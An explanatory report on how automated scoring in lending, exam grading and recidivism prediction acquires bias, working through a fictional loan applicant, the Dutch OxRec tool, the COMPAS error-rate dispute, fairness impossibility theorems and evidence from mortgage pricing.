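# Explaining and monitoring automated decisions in lending, education and criminal justice

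## What do these systems decide, and how does bias get into them?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that use past records of other people to estimate something about a person, so that an institution can act on the estimate. Lenders use them to approve loans and set interest rates. Schools use them to identify students who may drop out, exam boards have used them to award grades, and courts and probation services use them to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools to inform decisions about release before trial. Bias here means a systematic disadvantage that a system places on one group of people. It can come from the data, the design, the programming or the way an institution uses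 the result.

### From past records to a decision

Dana, a fictional applicant, asks a fictional lender for $10,000, to be repaid over three years. The lender has records of 50,000 earlier loans. Each record holds the inputs, meaning what the lender knew about the borrower on the day of the application, and how the loan turned out. To build a model, the lender must first choose a target, which is the outcome to predict, in a form that a computer can count. This lender chooses "fell 90 days behind within two years". That choice already leaves out later defaults, so a borrower who stops paying in month 30 counts as a success.

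Next comes training. A statistical procedure tries out weights for the inputs and keeps those whose estimates best fit the recorded outcomes. The lender holds back part of the records and tests the finished model on them, because a good fit to the training records guarantees little about new borrowers. For Dana, the finished model is a short sum:

| Input | Dana's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
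| Starting value | | | −3.40 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | 2 | +0.60 each | +1.20 |
| Share of income that goes to debt | 35% | +0.03 per point | +1.05 |
| Years in current job | 4 | −0.10 per year | −0.40 |
| Neighbourhood with many past defaults | yes | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Sum | | | −1.15 |

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−sum)) turns the sum into a probability, here 24%, which is Dana's score. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 20%, so it refuses Dana. The lender chose this threshold itself, rather than getting it from the training, as the point where it expects losses on bad loans to outweigh the interest on good ones. A lender with cheaper funding might have chosen 25% and approved her.

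A recidivism score, which estimates the chance that someone will offend again, has the same parts. Dutch probation officers used one such tool, OxRec, about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. It takes thirteen inputs, including age, sex, income, employment and drug misuse. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) reports in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk algorithm use") that, for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to the sum and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A formula converts the sum into a chance of reoffending within one or two years. For offences of any kind, a chance under 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. The probation officer considers the category when advising the court, and the judge decides.

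The grading model that England used in 2020 looks different but works in the same way. It predicted the results students would have got in exams that the government cancelled when the pandemic closed schools. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and for a rank order of the students. *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a one-page guide from the exam board Pearson, describes the next steps. The board took the school's spread of grades from 2017 to 2019, adjusted it for the prior attainment of the earlier and current students, and assigned the adjusted grades to the current students in rank order. According to the official analysis *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, the aim was to avoid grade inflation and to hold schools to a common standard.

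Lenders have begun to hand files to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps. Agents are usually built on language models, which neither OxRec nor the grading model used. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that First Internet Bank of Indiana used agents to cut the compliance review of a small-business loan application from 8–10 hours to less than one. Agents also speed up mortgage applications and handle routine servicing, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI tools now score business borrowers and draft the loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. A memo can carry bias as easily as a score can, because the banker who reads it sees only what the tool selected.

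### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected group is one defined by a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or age. If the lender added 0.4 to the sum of every applicant of Dana's ethnicity, that would be disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The lender's model does not use ethnicity, but it does use her neighbourhood. Where people of different ethnicities live apart, neighbourhood is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait, so the 0.4 is added mostly to the sums of applicants from one group. A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

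The lender might be able to justify the weight if people in Dana's neighbourhood really do default more often and it makes the model more accurate. But the civil rights report *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* argues that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, so a lender that looks can often find one that does less harm. It also argues that the rule against disparate treatment will rarely catch a scoring model, since most models have no input for race. Differences in base rates, the share of each group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, complicate the matter further. If 12% of one group and 8% of another fell behind on past loans, an accurate model will tend to refuse the first group more often, and people disagree about which measure of fairness should then apply.

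When Dana asks why the lender refused her, she wants an explanation, which is an account of how the model arrived at her score. The table above would give her one. An audit is a structured examination of the whole system at one time, by the lender or an outsider. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, with set limits that trigger a response. For example, the lender might count refusals by group each month and investigate if the gap between groups passes a fixed size.

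### How bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "biased data", which people often blame, is too broad a phrase to be useful. They illustrate this with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates women as less suitable for jobs. Collecting more data doesn't improve his model, because the data are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

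Recidivism tools have a flawed target, as the colleague did, because the records hold arrests and convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how often people offend but a large effect on how often the police catch them, the person in the heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences to get the same record and is less likely to offend again. A model trained on arrests will still give that person the higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood will make the model look more accurate in every test against arrest data, even though it ranks the two people wrongly on their risk of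 committing a crime.

From this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive the rule that an input should be left out if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the recorded outcome and falls with the true one, or the reverse. The mathematics is solid, but applying the rule requires assumptions about true offending, which nobody can observe. Even with 25,918 real felony arrests from a US county, the researchers had to simulate who went on to offend. Lenders can choose a bad target too. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes the Massachusetts Attorney General's July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, which the state had faulted for training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions".

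Inputs are similarly distorted when measurement differs by group. In Seattle, police concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same, according to research that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite. A count of prior arrests therefore means something different for each group. Accurate records can also do harm. If past discrimination left a group poorer, its members may default more often, and a model with perfect data will perpetuate the disadvantage. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and treat it as a question of values that better sampling cannot settle.

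Unrepresentative data are a simpler problem. Even if the lender sampled fairly, a group that makes up 5% of borrowers supplies about 2,500 of its 50,000 records, so the weights mostly reflect everyone else. Often the sampling is not fair. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) point out in *Bias in AI systems* that gaps in data are rarely random, since people with little access to services leave thinner records.

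Bias can also enter after a model is finished, as with OxRec. Its weights come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but Dutch officers apply them to Dutch suspects and to people who were never sent to prison, groups the weights were not fitted to. The definition of a job also changed. In the Swedish data it meant paid work of at least four hours a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children. The Inspectorate also found that a software error had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which raised the estimates for people outside prison and lowered them for prisoners. Suresh and Guttag mention that courts have used tools built to predict future crime to help determine the length of sentences.

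### The applicants who never got a loan

Because the lender refused Dana, it never finds out whether she would have repaid, and her file has no outcome when the lender next trains the model. This problem is called selective labels: outcomes are missing because of the decision itself. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting it as a consultant to a microlending company. It was easy to check the new model when it rejected applicants whom the human loan officers had approved, because the company had their repayment data. No such data existed for applicants whom the model would have approved but the officers had turned down. Liu and colleagues explain that bail decisions create the same problem, because a defendant in jail cannot fail to appear for trial.

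Many lenders use "reject inference", a family of methods that estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, based on the outcomes of accepted ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes these methods. The estimate fails if loan officers considered something that wasn't recorded in the file, such as an applicant's manner in an interview.

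An alternative is to calculate how wrong one could be. D'Amour explains a result by the statistician Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing a model with human officers. The gap between the best and worst case for the model is (1 + c) × s, where s is the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would approve, and c is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to that of approving a bad one. If s is 10% and the two errors cost the same, the gap is 20 percentage points. These applicants raise the model's error rate by 10 points relative to the officers' if all of them would have defaulted, and lower it by 10 points if all would have repaid. A trial that randomly assigns applicants to stricter and more lenient officers can narrow the gap but not eliminate it.

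### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

Dana's lender never entered her ethnicity, but her neighbourhood alone raised her score from 17.5% to 24%, which put her over the threshold. If the lender also removes neighbourhood and retrains the model, the weights of all the other inputs will change, as the Inspectorate notes. Any inputs that correlate with neighbourhood, perhaps debt or years in a job, will then supply part of the missing information.

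The original OxRec used migration background as an input. The Dutch version dropped it to avoid discrimination but kept income and a neighbourhood score. The Inspectorate says these inputs may still lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. The Dutch government replied that distinctions by neighbourhood and income can be justified under strict conditions (Tweede Kamer, 2026). *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, a defence of OxRec, asks for evidence on which inputs actually act as proxies, citing research that found a problem with past arrests but not with convictions for violent crime. It also asks what would replace the tool, since unaided human judgement may be less accurate and more biased. Both demands are reasonable, but they don't show that the neighbourhood score is harmless.

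Removing a sensitive attribute such as sex from a model can create errors. In OxRec's type of model, the weight of −1.364 for women means that a woman's estimated rate of violent reoffending is about a quarter of that of an otherwise identical man. Without sex as an input, the model would tend to give women scores well above their actual risk. Removing race does not correct a flawed prediction target either, since arrests would still be a poor record of crime. A lender that holds no data on ethnicity also cannot count its refusals by ethnicity.

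### How soon each field learns that it was wrong

By its own definition, Dana's lender must wait two years to know a loan's outcome, and a three-year loan can still fail in its last month. D'Amour observes that losses from bad approvals show up in the lender's own accounts, while the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant and goes unseen.

Recidivism scores take about as long to check. Analysts can check a two-year OxRec prediction only on cases that are at least two years old, and by then conditions may have changed. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, found that the links between risk factors and later arrest shift from one birth cohort to the next, a form of drift. Still, the delay explains only part of what went wrong in the Netherlands. The probation services adopted OxRec in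 2018 and could have begun checking two-year outcomes in 2020, but the Inspectorate discovered the swapped formulas only in 2025, when it reviewed the code.

A predicted grade may never be checked against an exam result. The nearest thing to a direct check was the government's offer, set out in Ofqual (2020), to let students unhappy with a calculated grade sit an exam once schools reopened. But the students who accepted presumably expected to do better, and they sat the exam after months of disrupted teaching, so their results are a weak guide to whether everyone else's grades were right.

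## How is bias measured, and why did two analyses of COMPAS disagree?

Once an institution knows how its predictions turned out, it can check whether the mistakes fell more heavily on one group than on another. There are several ways to measure this, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial recidivism score that the company Northpointe developed for the US criminal justice system. The dispute began in May 2016, when *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study by the US news organisation ProPublica, found that the score's errors were far less favourable to Black defendants than to white ones. Northpointe and three criminal justice researchers reanalysed the same data and found no bias. Both sides had calculated correctly but disagreed about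 which errors to count, and other researchers soon proved that a score can almost never satisfy both sides when the groups have different base rates.

### The Broward County study

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. The reporters matched names and birth dates to court records to see who had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

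To count errors, ProPublica had to turn the score into a yes-or-no prediction. It treated both medium and high scores as predictions that a person would reoffend, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. The final sample had 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

| Group and outcome | Rated low | Flagged | Total |
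|---|---|---|---|
| Black, not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Reading along the rows gives the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, for false positive rates of 44.8% and 23.5%. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 532 of 1,901 Black defendants and 461 of 966 white defendants as low risk, for false negative rates of 28.0% and 47.7%. The rate of false positives, which are errors against the defendant, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants, while the rate of false negatives, which are errors in the defendant's favour, was 1.7 times as high for white defendants.

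### The developer's reply

Northpointe read the table down the columns, comparing how often flagged defendants in each group were rearrested. This tells a probation officer, who can't know in advance who will be rearrested, how far to trust a flag. Of the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 1,369 were rearrested, a positive predictive value of 63.0%. For white defendants, it was 505 of 854, or 59.1%. A flag therefore meant about the same for both groups, and if anything slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. *Response to ProPublica*, a summary by Northpointe under its later name, Equivant, describes the score as equally accurate for both. ProPublica stood by its findings and said the company had dismissed the wrong predictions as being of "no practical use" to people who work in criminal justice.

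Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), independently reached the same conclusion as the company, and said they were not endorsing its product. They compared rearrest rates at each risk level. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. They also calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. COMPAS's AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants.

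Flores and colleagues also objected to the method. Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, but the reporters tested it on people awaiting trial. That is true, but Broward County was also using it on people awaiting trial, so the objection applies to the county at least as much as to the study. They also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. When they counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates were much lower, at 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew from about two to almost three.

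### Why both sets of figures can be right

The false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and positive predictive value (PPV) of a group depend on one another and on its base rate, p. Take a group of N people. Of these, pN will be rearrested, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; with a PPV of 0.60, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who will not be rearrested, so N cancels out:

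FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups whose base rates match those of Broward's Black and white defendants.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 514 | 394 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of these) | 334 | 256 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 223 | 171 |
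| Not rearrested | 486 | 606 |
| False positive rate | 46% | 28% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of people who are rearrested, but Group A still has a far higher false positive rate. More people in Group A are correctly flagged, so more are wrongly flagged too, and the wrong flags come from a smaller pool of people who will not be rearrested. Changing the score's formula cannot prevent this if the groups' rearrest rates, the reliability of a flag and the share of rearrested people missed all stay the same. The gap was even wider in the real data because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants.

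Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this equation and concluded that whenever base rates differ and the positive predictive values are equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. A developer can choose which equality to give up, but the consequences may be serious. To bring Black defendants' false positive rate down to the white level while holding their positive predictive value at the white figure of 0.591, COMPAS would need a false negative rate of about 0.7 for Black defendants, meaning it would miss seven in ten of those who went on to be rearrested. Chouldechova suggests it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, which a court could do by setting a different threshold for each group.

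A similar result holds for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people who score 30% have the outcome. The second is that people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who will not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

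If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let *a* be the average score of people who will have the outcome and *b* the average for everyone else. The group's average is then p × *a* + (1 − p) × *b*. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = *b*/(1 − *a*). If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, p/(1 − p) is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which means the score is never wrong.

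Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only in situations close to one of the exceptions. Their result covers any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's own estimates, so dropping the software would not avoid the conflict. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, examined a less strict requirement and found that a calibrated score can equalise one kind of error, such as false negatives, but that no method of doing so is better than replacing some of an existing model's predictions at random.

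### What other measures would ask of a lender or a school

Error rates and predictive values are only some of the ways to measure bias. The table below applies six measures to a lender and to a school that offers tutoring to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out.

| Measure | The lender must | The school must |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approve the same share of applicants in every group | offer tutoring to the same share of students in every group |
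| Four-fifths ratio | approve each group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group | offer tutoring to each group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate |
| Equalized odds | refuse the same share of good borrowers in every group, and approve the same share of bad ones | miss the same share of future dropouts in every group, and select the same share of other students |
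| Calibration within groups | ensure that about 20% of applicants who score 20% default, whatever their group | ensure the same for students and dropping out |
| Individual fairness | treat applicants alike if they are alike in ways that matter for repayment | treat students alike if they are equally in need of help |
| Counterfactual fairness | give each applicant the decision they would have got as a member of another group | do the same for each student |

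Demographic parity and the four-fifths ratio, which comes from US hiring guidelines, require only a count of decisions, not data on outcomes. COMPAS would fail the four-fifths test because it rated 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants as low risk, a ratio of 0.63, which is below 0.8. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 95% of another would pass with a ratio of 0.97, even though it refuses the second group two and a half times as often. Neither measure accounts for whether people can repay a loan or need tutoring. Chouldechova sees a use for demographic parity in hiring and admissions, where an institution may want or be required to take people in equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for recidivism.

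Equalized odds depends on outcomes, so selective labels make it hard to measure. The lender would have to know how many of the people it refused would have been good borrowers. A school can collect outcomes more easily because it sees who leaves, but if the tutoring works, some students whom the score flagged correctly will stay and look like false positives. The school should also care more about false negatives, because a student it misses gets no help, while a student it flags wrongly only gets tutoring they didn't need. For a defendant, the harmful error is a false positive.

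In 2012, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the idea that similar people should be treated similarly, which depends on deciding what makes two people alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that the proposal left similarity undefined and suggest defining it as similar risk. Everyone whose estimated risk is above a common threshold would then get the same decision.

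Under counterfactual fairness, the lender's decision about Dana is fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to another ethnic group, with everything that follows from her ethnicity changed as well. If she would then have lived in a neighbourhood with fewer defaults, the lender would have approved her. Dana's file has no entry for ethnicity, and changing that entry alone would not be enough anyway. To test for counterfactual fairness, an analyst needs a causal model, including how ethnicity affects where people live, and the data rarely show which model is right.

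### Do unequal error rates show bias?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates often don't indicate a double standard. Suppose a judge detains everyone whose risk of committing a violent crime is above 25%. That threshold would make sense if society were willing to detain four people to prevent one crime. The judge applies the same standard to everyone, but a group with more high-risk members will usually have a higher false positive rate, because error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold. A double standard would show up in the treatment of people near the threshold. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

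Using the Broward data on violent crime, they estimated that to equalise false positive rates, the court would need a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. They describe the first as too strict and the second as too lenient. They argue that some of the harm from the lenient threshold would fall on Black communities, because victims of violent crime often know the offender.

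They also show that a false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. In one exercise, they discarded information that separated low-risk from high-risk Black defendants. The false positive rates for Black and white defendants became equal when the AUC for Black defendants fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. In another example, prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug offences. If 500 such people were added to the Broward table, all rated low risk and none rearrested, the false positive rate for Black defendants would drop from 44.8% to 35.1%, even though the score had not changed and 500 more people faced criminal charges.

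So a gap in error rates is weak evidence that something is wrong with the score itself, but even if the score is calibrated, the gap can still be an injustice to people who did nothing to deserve a harsher penalty. Chouldechova shows that if a flag brings a harsher penalty, then among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and the lenient penalty. If a flag meant a year in jail and a low score meant none, Black defendants in Broward with no later arrest would have served 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts.

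Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and scores everyone by postal area alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated for both groups, and an auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong. But the scores, though accurate on average, are much cruder than they need to be, so the bank can still turn away nearly all Black applicants, including many it would have approved had it looked at their finances.

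COMPAS was also not calibrated for every group. In Broward, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. A woman who scored 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man who scored 5. ProPublica noticed a similar difference among people rated high risk, and reported that Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use. The tool as Broward used it was therefore biased against women by the company's own standard of fairness.

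### How unsolved crimes could change the result

Both analyses counted arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Missed offences matter less if police miss the same share in each group, but unequal shares could change the comparison considerably. Nobody knows how many reoffenders were missed, but suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100 of the 349 white defendants whom COMPAS seemed to have flagged wrongly had committed another crime, and that every Black defendant who did so was arrested. The positive predictive value for white defendants would rise from 59% to 71%, well above the 63% for Black defendants. A flag would then understate white defendants' risk relative to Black defendants' risk, which is a bias against Black defendants on the measure Northpointe chose.

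The two analyses also disagree about violent crime, which offers a partial check on the effect of biased arrest data because researchers believe arrests for violence reflect offending more evenly across races. Flores and colleagues found that Black defendants had more arrests for violence than white defendants at every level of risk (47% against 38% among those rated high), so there was no sign that the score exaggerated Black defendants' risk. ProPublica found that Black defendants were still twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged for violence. If arrests for violence are a fair record, biased arrest data cannot fully explain the gap in error rates.

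### The sampling error in the data

Researchers used the Broward data for three years before anyone pointed out a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters had assembled the two-year sample. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates when defendants were scored. The arrest records stopped around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The reporters had correctly removed the people in this group who had not been rearrested, but had mistakenly kept the 998 who had.

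| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rates cannot change, because they concern only people who were not rearrested. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra people had about the same mix of scores as the others who were rearrested. The original finding about error rates therefore holds, but the reply is somewhat weaker, because flags were less reliable than either side had thought and the gap between the groups' predictive values grew from about four points to six. Fewer than half of the flagged white defendants were rearrested. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had used the same data without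 noticing the problem. The base rates still differ by 13 points, so the measures still conflict.

### Later reanalyses and measures without a threshold

Later work has cast more doubt on another part of ProPublica's 2016 study, a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct the secret COMPAS formula. They found that the score seemed to fall steeply with age among young adults and more gently later on, although the company's documentation described a straight line. Once they subtracted this curve, the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race. They concede that only the company could confirm their reconstruction. They also built a model that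 used only age, and it was as unfair as COMPAS by the error-rate measure, presumably because the Black defendants were younger on average. This is further evidence that an ordinary input can produce a large gap in error rates.

More recent work has questioned the two-year cutoff. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) measured how long people stayed free before a new arrest, and compared Black and white defendants who had the same COMPAS risk level. It found no significant difference over follow-up periods of up to about seven months. Over longer periods the groups diverged, mainly among defendants rated low risk, which fits the 29% and 35% that Flores and colleagues had found after two years. So whether a score appears to mean the same for both groups depends partly on the length of the follow-up period.

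Han and colleagues suggest that the effects of unequal access to housing, jobs and support add up over time. That is plausible, but their data don't include any of these factors, and heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern. The early agreement is also weaker evidence than the later difference, because few people are rearrested within seven months and a test on few events can easily miss a real gap.

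If Dana's lender moved its threshold from 20% to 25%, its approval and error rates would change for every group, even though the model stayed the same. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, avoid this by using the scores directly instead of a threshold. They measure how far each person's score was from the actual outcome, rank everyone by the size of this error, and test whether one group's errors tend to be larger. Wrong predictions of 90% and 51% therefore count as errors of different sizes, not as the same mistake. On US mortgage data, all four models they tried failed the test. The models also ranked differently than on the usual measures, with tree-based models doing better than logistic regression, the type Dana's lender uses.

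Mortgage data of this kind show which applications lenders turned down, not who would have repaid, so a model can pass by imitating past decisions equally well for every group, even if those decisions were biased. Base rates also still affect the measure after the threshold is removed. If a model gives every member of a group a score equal to the group's base rate, p, the average distance between score and outcome is 2p(1 − p). This is 18 percentage points for a group in which 10% default and 42 points for one in which 30% do, although the scores are calibrated in both groups.

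## What harm has biased scoring done in lending?

Gaps between groups are easy to find in US lending. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimates that lenders were 2.9 percentage points more likely to turn down Black applicants than white ones. The gap was 2.2 points for Asian applicants and 1.5 for Latino applicants, in a sample where lenders turned down only 3.8% of all applications. Such gaps suggest bias but don't prove it, even after researchers adjust for what they know about each applicant, because the lender may have seen information missing from the data. Loans on which someone other than the lender bears the risk of default provide better evidence.

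### The same risk at a different price

US lenders sell many of the mortgages they make to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that cover the losses if borrowers default. The companies charge a fee for this, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. If the fee is the same for two borrowers, a difference in their interest rates cannot be payment for a difference in default risk.

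*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equal risk. The same was true of mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. The gaps were largest in neighbourhoods with a large minority population, and the estimated total cost to minority borrowers was over $450 million a year.

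This is strong evidence of harm, but it gives little reason to blame risk scores, because the comparison holds risk fixed. The extra cost arises when the lender sets the price. A lender might charge more where it has few competitors or where borrowers rarely seek a second quote, and a pricing program could learn to do this without any information about race. Borrowers can also pay more upfront to get a lower rate. If white borrowers do this more often, the gap in rates overstates the gap in total cost.

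Online lenders, which rely on algorithms instead of a meeting with a loan officer, had gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their gaps were smaller on FHA loans, both for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Taking the loan officer out of the process therefore seems to have helped mainly with FHA loans.

Lenders adopted statistical scoring partly to get rid of the prejudices of human credit managers. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) says that before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s, these managers decided by "judgment" or "intuition", and women typically needed a male co-signer whether or not they had a job.

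Frame, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders*, found that disparities in mortgage lending shrink significantly when minority borrowers work with minority loan officers. These borrowers also default less often. If the officers were merely more lenient, one would expect more defaults, so they are probably better at telling which applicants will repay. This is a reason not to leave decisions to whichever officer an applicant happens to get, but it is a weaker reason to use software, which can only use what somebody has recorded in the file.

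### Who gains from a more accurate model

Dana's lender scored her with a simple sum. Machine-learning models can capture curved relationships and combinations of factors that a sum misses. Suppose the simple model gives two borrowers the same 10% chance of default, but a more flexible model estimates 6% for one and 14% for the other. The first borrower will get a better rate, and the second will get a worse rate or be refused. If borrowers of the second kind are more common in one ethnic group, the more accurate model will widen the gap between groups.

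Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted defaults on US mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models, then used a simple model of the credit market to work out the interest rate each borrower would pay. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. Differences in rates grew both between and within groups.

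A flexible model can also widen gaps by inferring an applicant's race from permitted inputs and using it as a predictor. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the widening to flexibility itself rather than to this inference, so most of it would remain even if proxies were removed.

These are projections, since the researchers did not observe a lender switching from one kind of model to the other. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) summarises the result this way: machine learning expanded credit overall but widened the racial gap in rates. Whether the wider gap counts as bias depends on the measure. The borrower whose estimate rose from 10% to 14% is worse off, but the new estimate is more accurate, and under the old one safer borrowers were covering part of that person's cost.

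### Why noise alone can cause unequal refusals

A score can be right on average for a group but inaccurate for the individuals in it. People with thin files, meaning few past loans or a short credit history, are hard to tell apart. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants differ only in that one has thick files and the other has thin ones. In each group, half have a 10% chance of default and half have a 40% chance. The score places people in the correct half 90% of the time in the thick-file group and 60% of the time in the thin-file group.

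| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a good score | 500 | 500 |
| Default rate among them | 13% | 22% |
| Applicants with a bad score | 500 | 500 |
| Default rate among them | 37% | 28% |
| Approved if the lender accepts up to 20% risk | 500 | 0 |
| Approved if the lender accepts up to 30% risk | 500 | 1,000 |

A good score is weaker evidence of low risk for applicants with thin files, because 200 of the 500 who have good scores are high-risk. The lender must assume that those 500 have a 22% chance of default. Its threshold is 20%, so it refuses everyone with a thin file, including 500 people whose risk is 10%. Most people with thick files and the same risk get loans. This happens even though the scores are calibrated.

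Noise makes a lender treat everyone in a group more like the group's average member. A cautious lender will then refuse too many of them, and a generous one will approve too many, as the last row shows. Being approved by mistake does little to help the borrower, who is left with a loan they are likely to default on.

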